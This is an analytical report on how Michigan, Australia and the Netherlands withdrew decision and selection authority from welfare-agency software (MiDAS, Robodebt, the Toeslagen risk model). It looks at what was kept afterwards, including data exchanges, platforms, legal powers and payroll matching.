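# Removing automated decision authority while keeping the platform and data pipelines

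## What an automated decision system consists of, and what can be withdrawn from it

An automated decision system is software that a public body uses to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. Benefit agencies use such systems to calculate payments, look for fraud and claim money back. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) counted 61 paused or cancelled systems across Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, 31 of them already in use. A government can also carry out a partial reversal, in which software loses the power to decide about people, or to pick them out for checking, while some or all of the surrounding infrastructure stays, including the computer platform, incoming records, suppliers and legal powers. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have each done this, which raises the question of whether the remaining infrastructure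 makes a return to automation more likely.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned to private vendors for software to verify eligibility and catch fraud after the recession had left it owing the federal government $3.8 billion, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) opened to claimants in October 2013, and in August 2015 the agency turned off the feature that decided fraud cases automatically, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, on FindLaw. Redden and colleagues accordingly list MiDAS as stopped only "for automated fraud assessments".

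Robodebt is the common name for the Income Compliance Program of Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian social security. The programme compared the income benefit recipients reported with tax-office records, and calculated some debts by averaging the tax-office figure. According to Clarke's case study, it was meant to save labour costs and recover more overpayments. The agency tells its staff in *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that the programme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under a series of names until late 2019. In November 2019 the agency stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. It says on its public page, *Information about Robodebt*, that the programme ended that month. But fifteen months later the Australian Government (2021) rejected a Senate committee's call to terminate the programme and replied that income compliance activity would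 continue.

Toeslagen, an office of the Dutch tax administration, pays allowances for rent, childcare and other costs. Its platform, TVS, calculates how much each household should get. From April 2013 to November 2019 the office also used a statistical risk model to select rent and childcare benefit applications for officials to check by hand, according to the state secretary's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2021). Management shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law, but kept TVS.

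### One claim, from record to collection

Suppose a shop worker, Anna, earns 1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims a benefit of 300 a week for the remaining eight. In each week she claims, she truthfully reports no earnings. In this invented scheme, anyone who earns 500 or more in a week gets no benefit for that week.

The agency registers Anna's claim on its platform, the software on which it also calculates entitlements, sends notices and makes payments. After the quarter ends, her former employer reports her wages to the tax office, which forwards them to the agency as a single figure, 6,500, with no dates. The agency can then do data matching, which means comparing records about the same person from two sources to find discrepancies. The data pipeline is the standing arrangement for collecting, transferring and matching these records and passing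 them on for use in decisions.

Anna's reports cover single weeks and the employer's report covers a quarter, so the software needs a rule to compare them. Its rule divides the employer's total of 6,500 by 13, which gives 500 a week, and then flags the eight weeks for which Anna reported nothing. The two records do differ, but the flag isn't evidence of when she earned the money.

The agency decides what the software may do with a flag. If a rule turns the flag directly into a debt of 2,400 (eight weeks at 300) before anyone has opened the file, the software has decision authority. This is the power to produce an outcome that binds a person, such as a fraud finding, a debt or a stopped payment, without further judgement by an official. Robodebt's software had this authority for a time. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the finding of the royal commission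 into the scheme that there was no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase.

The agency may instead send the flags to a queue. A selection model is a set of rules or a statistical model that picks cases for checking. It ranks the flagged cases, and an official examines those at the top. The software then has selection authority, the power to choose whose case officials check or delay, while an official makes the final decision. Selection can hurt Anna even if the official clears her, because the agency may hold back her money while her file waits. New applicants whom the Dutch model picked waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment.

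Finally, the platform sends Anna a notice with a deadline. If she misses it, the agency collects the debt, for instance by taking her tax refund. Clarke distinguishes automated inferencing, automated decision-making and automated action in Robodebt. All three occur in Anna's case, where the software infers 500 a week, decides that she owes 2,400, and acts by seizing the refund. An agency can take the decision away from the software and still let it make the inference and seize the refund.

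In Michigan, both kinds of authority operated side by side. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reported on 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. A computer program had resolved 40,195 of them, and in the other 22,589 a program had opened the case and then referred it to an investigator. The agency reversed 85 percent of the computer's findings and 44 percent of those in the referred cases. Investigators probably caught some errors, although the program did not refer cases at random and may have passed on the stronger ones. Even so, a 44 percent reversal rate is bad for cases that an investigator was supposed to have examined.

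Scholars disagree about whether selection counts as automated decision-making. Redden and colleagues include any technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, excludes software that only aids an official, and counts Robodebt because it raised overpayments with no human decision-maker. By Carney's definition, an agency that moved Anna's flag from the debt rule to the official's queue would no longer be running an automated decision system. That definition is sensible for a lawyer identifying which decisions need special safeguards, but the broader one is more useful for studying reversals because the agency would still have the wage feed, the matching and the flag.

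### Legal powers, suppliers and staff

To use this software, the agency needs a legal power to obtain the employer's figures and another to recover money. It may also need a third under which a computer's output counts as an official's act. A ban on automated findings can leave the first two powers in place. Michigan later prohibited fraud determinations based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Such a law does not stop an agency from matching records or flagging people.

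If a supplier contract leaves an agency in control of the decision rules, the agency can withdraw a rule without ending the contract. In Michigan, the company FAST Enterprises configured its ready-made software for the agency and developed the letter templates, but the agency had exclusive control of the "logic trees", the branching rules that led to a fraud finding.

Staff are an easily overlooked part of an automated decision system, and a shortage of them can be the first thing that stops it. The Dutch office checked only as many applications each month as its officials could handle. In November 2019 it stopped using its risk model because it needed those officials for a growing backlog of objections and complaints, eight months before the model was shut down on legal grounds. Agencies can also come to depend on the algorithm. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues,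 2024) describes how American officials scrambled to devise a new process and train human assessors after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care.

### Degrees of reversal

An agency can prevent another case like Anna's in several ways, listed here roughly from the easiest to undo to the most laborious.

| Degree of reversal | What stops in Anna's case | What stays in place |
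|---|---|---|
| Pausing | New debts and collection, for the time being | Everything, including her flag |
| Requiring an official's approval | Debts that take effect with no signature | The wage feed, the matching, the proposed figure of 2,400, the notice and the collection |
| Removing one rule | The division of 6,500 by 13 | The wage feed, the matching and every other rule |
| Retiring a model | The ranking of flagged cases | The platform, the wage feed and the past cases from which staff built the model |
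| Ending a data exchange | New wage records from the tax office | Records already received, and the matching software |
| Deleting data | Her stored wage record, flag and score | The software, and the legal power to collect the records again |
| Replacing the platform | The old software | Whatever records and rules the agency carries over, and its legal powers |

A pause lasts as long as the reason for it. In a *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelink's compliance program*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that Services Australia had paused debt recovery and compliance activity because of a court case, and also because of bushfires and the COVID-19 pandemic, which have nothing to do with whether a debt calculation is right.

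Requiring an official's approval changes who is responsible for a decision, but it may not change the decision itself. Michigan told a court that its employees now reviewed and issued all fraud determinations, and argued that this made a lawsuit over MiDAS moot. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Metro Times that the problems persisted despite the human oversight. Much depends on how easily the official can reject the software's recommendation. Before MiDAS existed, the consultancy CSG had advised the state's unemployment agency to have the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review, and to send the case to a manager whenever the examiner disagreed, so an examiner who disagreed would have had to persuade a manager. Requiring approval for one kind of decision also leaves the software's other functions in place. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) described MiDAS as programmed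 to allow a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact.

Removing a single rule can be narrower than it sounds. Australia gave up debts based *solely* on averaged income, which leaves room for averaging alongside other evidence. The Dutch office dropped its indicator for Dutch nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, but kept using the model until November 2019. In 2020 it went further and retired the whole model, but it had already begun developing a successor that year. It decided to build the successor from scratch, without reusing the old examples of correct and incorrect applications.

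Dismantling means removing the infrastructure itself by ending data exchanges, deleting data and models, retiring platforms and closing contracts. The three governments were more cautious here. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described the exchanges between Services Australia and the tax office as "currently operating" and recommended legal advice on them and tighter governance. Dutch ministers promised limited deletion. Public bodies would first identify where nationality data was used, then test whether that use was lawful, and then correct or erase data based on risk models that had used it unlawfully.

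Replacing the platform is last in the table because it takes the most work, though it does not necessarily remove the most. Michigan shut down its online, phone and office unemployment services for a week in November 2026 so that staff could move historical and current claimant records into a new platform called MiUI (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). MiUI replaced a 14-year-old system on 9 November. State leaders presented the change as part of a broader philosophy of automating standard procedures to free staff for complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Officials named routine tasks such as filing a claim and certifying each week, not fraud findings. But the agency evidently still wanted to automate after replacing the old software and keeping the records.

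An agency's latent capacity is whatever it keeps that lets it hand decisions to software again faster or more cheaply than by starting from scratch. Most of the items in the right-hand column of the table could qualify. Renewed delegation means giving software decision or selection authority again after that authority has been withdrawn, in the old form or a new one. Anna's agency would be doing this if it restored the debt rule or trained a new model to rank flags from the same wage feed.

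Johnson and colleagues distinguish repairing an algorithm from abandoning it, which means deciding to stop developing or using it because of its harms. A partial reversal involves some of each, since the agency abandons one use of the software and keeps operating the rest. They also discuss the "algorithmic imprint", the infrastructure and habits that remain after an algorithm is no longer used. Their clearest example of reuse happened outside the agencies. After the Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive-policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself, and another company later acquired the firm's intellectual property and kept versions of the algorithms going.

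Keeping infrastructure does not by itself show that an agency intends to automate again. A benefit agency needs a platform to pay anyone at all, and Johnson and colleagues found that organisations dropped stand-alone algorithms much more easily than those on which other processes depended. If an agency does automate again, the infrastructure it kept may have sped up the return without causing it, since an agency under pressure to cut costs might have automated even if it had to buy everything new. Stronger evidence of causation would be a case in which an agency reused a particular feed, rule, contract or power and the cost of building it afresh would have deterred it.

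## How Michigan and Australia stopped software from issuing decisions

MiDAS and Robodebt could both make the mistake in Anna's case, spreading an employer's total evenly over the weeks or fortnights for which people claim benefits. If a claimant did not correct the resulting figures in time, a rule turned them into a debt, and in Michigan into a finding of fraud as well. Both agencies eventually gave up the spread figures and the automatic outcome. Michigan switched off the automatic finding first, in August 2015, and agreed to use week-by-week wage records in a settlement eighteen months later. Australia started with the figures, barring debts based on averaged income alone in November 2019. That also disabled the automatic outcome, because the agency had no other number to use when someone failed to answer.

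### From a wage discrepancy to a fraud finding in MiDAS

Michigan's call for tenders, which the state developed with the consultancy CSG, required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The software also had to issue a determination from whatever information it had when a party failed to return a questionnaire. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quoted both requirements in a ruling on the Cahoo lawsuit, which five claimants brought against the suppliers and several agency managers. That ruling and one from December 2020 in the same case describe the procedure in detail, but both came before any trial, so some of the facts were still in dispute.

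The procedure began when MiDAS flagged a discrepancy between the wages an employer had paid and what the claimant had certified. CSG had advised the agency to "prorate earnings" when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The agency adopted this advice as a policy called income spreading.

One of the five plaintiffs, Khadija Cole, drew benefits from March to June 2014. According to a notice the agency issued to her in February 2015, she had earned $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June. These figures are consistent with a total of $9,534.85 spread evenly over 13 weeks, though a fixed salary could also produce them. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found evidence in the record that the agency had flagged her claim because of income spreading. In its later ruling, the court called spread income "falsified evidence".

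After the flag, MiDAS issued a questionnaire, the only stage of the procedure that staff could not carry out themselves. Claimants who had chosen electronic correspondence had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. The agency put electronic questionnaires in the claimant's online account and emailed the claimant to check it. Cole's questionnaire about the thirteen weeks went out more than seven months after the last of them, and she testified that she never received it. The form consisted of multiple-choice answers that the software could process. Unlike the agency's older questionnaires, it did not set out the facts behind the accusation or warn that silence would lead to a fraud finding, although CSG had recommended clearer wording.

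If a claimant did not reply in time, the agency treated her as having *knowingly and intentionally* misrepresented or concealed information. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS was not programmed to determine a claimant's intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

The agency's records show how quickly a case could close. For each stage, they list the employee who moved the case forward, or the word "batch" if MiDAS did. An employee opened Cole's case, and two weeks after the questionnaire went out, MiDAS moved it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, had answered three paper questionnaires in 2012, before MiDAS existed. In December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into the new system and opened the fraud cases. MiDAS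 closed them about four hours later, and the agency posted four fraud determinations to his account the same day. The agency reversed the determinations after a late appeal.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a list of overpayments and two notices of determination, which had the same title and form number but different contents. In these documents the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. The claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded the overpayment, interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, depending on whether that amount reached $500. If the claimant did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. Cole's overpayment was $4,706, for thirteen weeks at $362, and the fourfold penalty of $18,824 brought the total to $23,530. She later admitted fraud in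 a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case is better evidence of how the procedure worked than of whether she had been honest.

FAST and CSG, the two suppliers still in the lawsuit, called automatic adjudication a "myth" and argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases. This was partly right, because staff could also make fraud findings, and in the file of another plaintiff, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside all but one of the relevant entries. But the staff used the same logic trees as MiDAS, and those trees required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. An employee who followed them would reach the same result as the software, though more slowly. The agency could therefore withdraw the software's authority to apply this rule without changing the rule itself.

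### What changed in 2015

In April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported this figure from the Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), an audit published in February 2016. Around August 2015, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, ordered staff to shut off automatic adjudication because employees had told her the system was finding fraud too often.

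Moffett-Massey, the agency's director, had ordered automatic adjudication turned off but did not concede that it was unlawful. On 4 September an administrator at the US Department of Labor, which was reviewing the agency, warned her that every fraud determination required a complete investigation and a chance for the claimant to rebut the allegations, and that "the determination may not be made by an automated system". A week later she replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no substantive limit on automatic adjudication. The department disagreed and formally found a violation in November. Nothing in Moffett-Massey's order would have stopped her or a successor from turning the feature back on.

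The order was also narrow. The agency had set out to automate as much of the claims process as possible, and in August 2015 it turned off automatic adjudication only for fraud claims, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of an appeals court ruling. The problems probably extended beyond fraud claims, since the February 2016 audit found that judges had sided with the agency in only 21 percent of non-fraud cases.

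In the autumn of 2015, the agency announced that employees would double-check MiDAS's fraud findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Government Technology also reported that the agency kept using MiDAS but required people to verify fraud determinations. An employee who double-checks a finding starts from the software's answer rather than from the evidence, as an investigator would. The FOX 17 article also covered a further audit, in which the state's auditors called on the agency to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

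### What the Zynda settlement required

On 2 February 2017, Michigan committed to the order by settling *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit brought on behalf of the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several people accused of fraud. David Blanchard, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told reporters that the agreement contained safeguards to ensure that claimants heard about accusations and had time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

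In the agreement, the state also promised to suspend all collection activity under the automated system and to review the fraud findings it had reached while automatic adjudication was on. The agency said the review covered about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 people. The review finished that August, when the Michigan Talent Investment Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists several commitments for new cases. The agency would keep investigating to federal standards, with trained staff reviewing all potential fraud cases. It would send fraud determinations by post as well as email and make all reasonable attempts to reach people. It would not collect while a claimant's appeal was pending, and it would keep revising its forms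 so people could understand them. It would also continue to obtain employers' wage records in a form that let it attribute wages to a particular week.

The commitment on wage records addressed the cause of the problem, because an agency that knows what Cole earned in each of the thirteen weeks doesn't need to spread a total evenly across them. The other terms fixed particular steps in the old procedure. A mailed letter would reach someone who no longer checked an online account, and a delay in collection would stop the agency from seizing a tax refund before a judge had heard the case.

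The agency presented most of these terms as existing policy, saying the agreement "codifies practices" it had put in place after August 2015. But the agreement turned what had been the director's choice into an obligation to the plaintiffs, and the legislature later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. Neither the court's summary of the settlement nor the agency's mentions any limit on automatically matching records, flagging claimants or sending questionnaires. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a reply to state auditors, still described MiDAS as programmed to create a case and send a fact-finding questionnaire when information conflicted.

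The courts never issued a final ruling on the old procedure. Early in the Cahoo case, the federal appeals court held that, if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, they had a clear right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits. In June 2023, however, it ruled for the two supervisors who were still defendants. Only four plaintiffs remained by then, and the court wrote that the software had targeted them without immediately depriving them of any benefits (opinion posted by the Cleveland Law Library). They had not shown a breach of *clearly established* law, the test for holding an official personally liable. An agency could read that ruling as leaving open whether the design was lawful, which makes the settlement and the later state law more important as barriers to reinstating it.

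### How averaging invents a debt

Australian law sets a person's benefit each fortnight according to what they earned in that fortnight, but the tax office assesses income by the year. In his report as Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, Manthorpe (2021) explains that the agency estimated fortnightly income by averaging the tax-office amount over the fortnights in the relevant period.

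Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. The job then ends, and the worker lives on benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Suppose also that a person on benefit may earn A$100 a fortnight freely (the free area) and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that (the taper). Real rates differ, but the arithmetic works in the same way:

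- Averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight
- Supposed debt: A$450 × 13 = A$5,850

The worker owes nothing. Averaging also understates the worker's earnings by A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights, but this does not cancel the error, because the worker received no benefit during that time. Robodebt could add a 10 percent penalty, here A$585, which the government called a recovery fee.

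The result depended heavily on the dates the employer entered. The software usually spread the money over the period of employment the employer gave, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme, which the legal blog barnoldlaw reposted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If the warehouse had given the correct dates, the software would have placed all A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year, and if the warehouse had given the whole year, the software would have calculated the A$5,850 debt. Correct dates would not have protected a casual worker who claimed benefit during the job and whose hours varied from fortnight to fortnight.

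Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because entitlements under the law depended on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging, and it falsely described the method of assessing income as unchanged.

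### Who had to prove what in each version of Robodebt

Before 2015, officials examined about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officials used averaging only as a last resort. The agency had to establish that a debt existed, and it had the legal power to get the evidence.

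The new scheme started with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old pace, officials would have needed about 43 years to work through them. The government's expected savings therefore depended on getting recipients to do the work themselves online.

| Version | Start | Who had to establish the fortnightly income | What happened if the person did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reviews | Before 2015 | An official | The official could demand pay records from the employer, and averaged only as a last resort |
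| Pilots and "interim process" | 2015 | The recipient | Staff relied on the tax-office figure |
| Online Compliance Intervention | July 2016, in full from September | The recipient, online | The system averaged the tax-office figure |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 | The recipient, on a site that was easier to use | The agency relied on averaging |
| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | The recipient, on a new site | The agency relied on averaging until November 2019 |
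| The same site after the instruction | November 2019 | The agency, which needed proof beyond its own averaging | The agency could not raise a debt from averaging alone |

The table shows that the burden of proof shifted a year before the online system opened. In the interim process of 2015, staff worked through about 100,000 discrepancies by hand, using the same method the agency was designing the system to automate. When the agency later searched for debts based on averaging, it initially left out those it had raised between July 2015 and the system's opening in July 2016. After adding these and others its systems had missed, it found more than 97,000 further debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Australian staff, like Michigan's examiners, had been applying the faulty rule manually.

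Under the Online Compliance Intervention, the agency sent 20,000 notifications a week from September 2016, as many as the files officials had previously reviewed in a year. The letters told people "You need to tell us", although the agency did not issue them under any of its legal powers to demand information. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

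Many people were unlikely to respond. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact, and some of the letters concerned jobs held five years earlier. Responding was also risky, because the site showed the employer's name and the total earnings for a period without warning people that the agency would average the total if they confirmed it. By 27 January 2017, the agency had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

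The two later versions made it easier for people to confirm their income but still left the task to them. The Employment Income Confirmation site was partly a response to a 2017 investigation by the Ombudsman's office, which had led to eight recommendations. Manthorpe's list of them includes clearer letters, support for vulnerable people, staff training and better evaluation. The office also asked for more help with gathering records in limited circumstances. These changes helped people who still had old payslips, but they did not shift the burden of proof back to the agency, and a person who never saw the letter could still end up with a debt based on averaged income.

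### The November 2019 instruction and the Amato orders

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that Services Australia would no longer raise debts from averaged tax-office income data "without other proof points". Eight days later, with the government's consent, the Federal Court made orders in *Amato v The Commonwealth of Australia* declaring that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that Ms Amato owed a debt under the Social Security Act. The declaration covered only her debt, but hundreds of thousands of other debts rested on the same kind of evidence.

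The announcement was narrower than the legal problem. Suppose the warehouse worker had found bank statements covering three of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging would fill in the other ten and produce a debt of A$4,500. It is hard to tell from the wording whether that debt had "other proof points", because the statements covered none of the ten fortnights that made up the debt. In practice the agency also froze recovery of partly averaged debts once it had identified them.

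It was less generous where a person had apparently accepted the average. Staff sorted the existing debts into categories, including one for averaged debts with "clear evidence" on file that the person had agreed the figures reflected their earnings. Such an agreement might mean very little because of how the first site had invited people to confirm an annual total. Manthorpe concluded that the agency should have frozen recovery of these debts immediately.

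The instruction alone also did not help people who were already repaying. The agency had never recorded which debts came from averaging, so staff had to inspect them one by one, and it kept recovering each debt until they had checked it. They began with records in which at least 90 percent of the earnings entries were consecutive and identical, because that pattern was very likely to come from averaging. Cole's record, with thirteen weeks at $733.45, would have been among the first to be checked. Staff had assessed 96 percent of the debts by the end of February 2020. Manthorpe argued that the agency should have paused recovery of every debt from the programme and restarted it only for those that proved sound. Services Australia replied that its debt system could not easily freeze those debts separately.

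For new reviews, the agency needed other evidence, some of which also required inference. Bank statements show pay after tax, but the benefit rules use pay before tax, so staff converted the after-tax figures to before-tax ones. This is likely to produce far smaller errors than averaging, because the deposits show when the money arrived. Manthorpe still recommended that the agency rely on a converted figure without other proof only if the person expressly confirmed it.

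On 29 May 2020, six months after referring only to averaging "without other proof points", the government announced that it would refund what people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Services Australia then reduced the outstanding ones to zero. By August the agency had counted 525,648 such debts, about 70 percent of all those raised under the programme. In July Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Social Services, told a Senate committee that averaging was a legally insufficient basis for a debt, whether the agency used it fully or partially.

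Averaged debts ended in May 2020, but income compliance reviews continued. Even after a refund, the agency could raise a new debt for the same period on better evidence, and Manthorpe urged it to tell people so. He also asked it to correct its earlier letters to people whose reviews had started before November 2019 and were still under way.

### The two changes compared

Each agency removed one inference and one automatic step. Michigan stopped spreading wages across weeks and no longer let MiDAS issue fraud findings by itself. Australia stopped treating averaged income as sufficient proof of a debt, which also ended the debts that followed automatically when people did not respond.

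When a debt depends on arithmetic, better data matter more than human review. An official who approved the A$5,850 debt because the average looked plausible would be as wrong as the software, while a program that had the worker's actual fortnightly pay would correctly find no debt without an official's help. But fraud depends on intention, and even a perfect record of Cole's weekly wages could not have shown whether she meant to mislead anyone. Michigan needed a person to investigate intent, and it needed to stop treating an unanswered form as proof of it.

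The changes also differed in how easy they were to make. Michigan could turn off a feature and leave the rest of MiDAS running. Services Australia could change its rule in a day but then took months to find the debts that the old rule had produced. Poor record-keeping caused that delay, not the averaging method. A single field on each file showing how staff or software had calculated the debt would have avoided most of it.

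Both agencies could keep matching records and running the software around the decision. Michigan was still using MiDAS to send questionnaires during the pandemic. In April 2021, almost a year after the refund announcement, Services Australia was still running the Check and Update Past Income site, where people went to explain discrepancies with their tax records.

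## The data matching and stored records that remained

In 2021, Australians were still going online to explain discrepancies that came from a data pipeline more than ten years older than Robodebt. Services Australia had stopped averaging but kept collecting wage records and comparing them with its own. The Dutch government went further in 2020 by switching off a register of suspected fraud and retiring a risk model, but it kept copies of much of the data, partly because the people it had wronged needed them as evidence.

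### The wage exchange behind Robodebt

Australian employers send the tax office a payment summary showing what they paid each worker. In its 2000–01 budget, the government announced a pilot to compare these summaries with the income that benefit recipients had declared. According to Services Australia's *Program Protocol Pay-As-You-Go (PAYG) Data-Matching* (2017), the pilot ran in two phases between December 2001 and June 2003. In May 2004 the benefits agency, then called Centrelink, lodged a protocol with the Privacy Commissioner for a continuing data exchange. Since 1987, the agency had also been matching the tax forms that people fill in when they start a job.

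Once a year, the agency sends the tax office a file on everyone who receives an income support payment. The tax office searches its payment summaries for these people and returns only high-confidence matches. The agency then checks the identities again by comparing surname, first name, middle initial and date of birth. If the income on the summary differs from what the person declared, the agency selects that person for review. It may also review a partner who receives a benefit, since one partner's wages can reduce the other's payment.

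Under the 2017 protocol, the person gets a letter and has at least 28 days to respond. If they don't, the agency decides using the tax office's information. The agency wrote that the matching process "remains unchanged since 2004" and that only the number of reviews had grown. The matching may have been unchanged, but the agency changed how it used the results. Under Robodebt, the tax data became the "primary source" of information about earnings, according to a royal commission finding quoted by King (2023) in *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*.

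The exchange had therefore run for about eleven years before anyone used it to raise debts automatically. Keeping a data match does not force an agency to automate, but when the government wanted savings in 2015, it already had a feed, a legal basis for requesting the data and a backlog of unexamined discrepancies. This is about as clear an example of latent capacity as the Australian case offers, and it predates the scandal.

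### What payroll reporting changed

In September 2020, a few months after the government promised to refund averaged debts, Services Australia announced a new match using payroll data. Employers send this data to the tax office through Single Touch Payroll every time they pay their staff. iTnews' *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments* reported that the government had expected automated income reporting to save A$2.1 billion over four years. So the government still had a financial motive after Robodebt, but better data gave the agency a more defensible way to pursue savings.

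The exchange ran almost continuously from December 2020, according to the Services Australia protocol (2021). The agency sends names, birth dates, addresses and contact details to the tax office. The tax office adds the people it can confidently identify to a shared register and returns their employers' names, the dates of each pay period and their total pay for the year so far. Services Australia expected about 205 million pay reports a year, covering 10 to 12 million people. These people include some partners and former partners of recipients, and people who no longer receive a benefit but still owe the agency money.

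Services Australia's staff guidance, *Single Touch Payroll (STP)*, explains that the software calculates each payment by subtracting the year-to-date total in one pay report from the total in the next. The warehouse worker who earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights would have a total of A$24,000 after the twelfth pay and A$26,000 after the thirteenth, so the software would show A$2,000 for that fortnight. During the following 13 fortnights on benefit, the employer would report no pay and the software would have nothing to fill in, so the false debt of A$5,850 could not arise from these figures.

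A change in the law in March 2020 also made the data easier to use. Recipients now report income when an employer pays it rather than when they earn it, so the agency doesn't have to work out which days a payment covers.

Subtracting one year-to-date total from the next can still give the wrong income. If an employer leaves A$200 out of one report and adds it to the next total, the software will display A$1,150 for a fortnight in which the worker's payslip shows A$950. The agency warns its staff about this error and expects customers to correct the figure. Customers can't opt out of having their income filled in, but they must confirm it before the agency applies it to their record. A careless confirmation could produce a wrong payment, as it could on the first Robodebt site. The error would be much smaller, though, and the person would be checking a recent payslip rather than trying to remember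 a job from five years earlier.

The agency has also given software a part in deciding whom to check. Six triggers can send a customer who reports online to a compliance officer:

- rejecting an employer twice
- changing the first income figure from an employer
- lowering the income by more than A$299 in two consecutive fortnights
- lowering it by more than A$299 in two separate fortnights within six months
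- confirming full-time ongoing work while on a disability or carer payment
- rejecting full-time ongoing status in two consecutive fortnights while on one of those payments

Five of the six triggers apply when someone disagrees with the payroll record, so a customer who correctly fixes an employer's mistake can become a case for compliance staff. The triggers amount to a simple selection model. Services Australia describes the aim as early education to prevent both underpayments and overpayments, which would be a mild consequence. This is difficult to check because the agency withholds the procedure its officers follow, *Single Touch Payroll (STP) interventions*, as potentially exempt from freedom of information law.

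When the match began, Services Australia promised not to decide anyone's eligibility or entitlement based only on payroll data, but it was already planning to use the data for other purposes. The 2021 protocol allows the agency to use the data to contact former recipients who owe money and to work out what they can afford to repay. Staff now have a separate procedure for this, Services Australia's *Single Touch Payroll debt recovery data match*.

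Other departments have since joined in. The tax office agreed to supply payroll data for apprenticeship programmes from October 2021. In December 2024, Chen (2024) reported in *ATO shares payroll data to monitor mutual obligations, provider claims* that the tax office would also supply the data to the government's employment services programme, with no compliance action for the time being. That programme oversees what jobseekers must do to keep their benefits, so a later government could use the same feed for enforcement without building a new one.

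### Which exchanges still run, and whether they are lawful

It is unclear whether Services Australia still runs the annual data match that fed Robodebt. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) refers to it as a current programme, and in May 2026 Services Australia's public *Data matching* page still linked to the 2017 protocol. But the tax office's list of its data exchanges, *Exchanging data with other Australian Government agencies* (ATO, 2025), does not include the annual match.

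The Australian National Audit Office reported in *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025) that Services Australia had written 32 data-matching protocols between 1991 and 2024 but published only 13. None of the 13 indicated whether its programme was active, paused or finished.

| Data from the tax office | How often | Use | Is it still running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' payment summaries | Yearly | Finding undeclared wages | Probably, but the public documents conflict |
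| Payroll reports | Almost continuously | Filling in income, choosing people to contact, recovering debts | Yes, according to current staff guidance |
| Forms from people starting a job | Weekly, about 100,000 records | Stopping unemployment benefit when work begins | Yes, according to the tax office in June 2025 |
| Income from tax returns, under a 1990 law | Up to nine times a year | Checking eligibility and detecting fraud | The tax office lists it, but Services Australia reported that it had stopped using the law |

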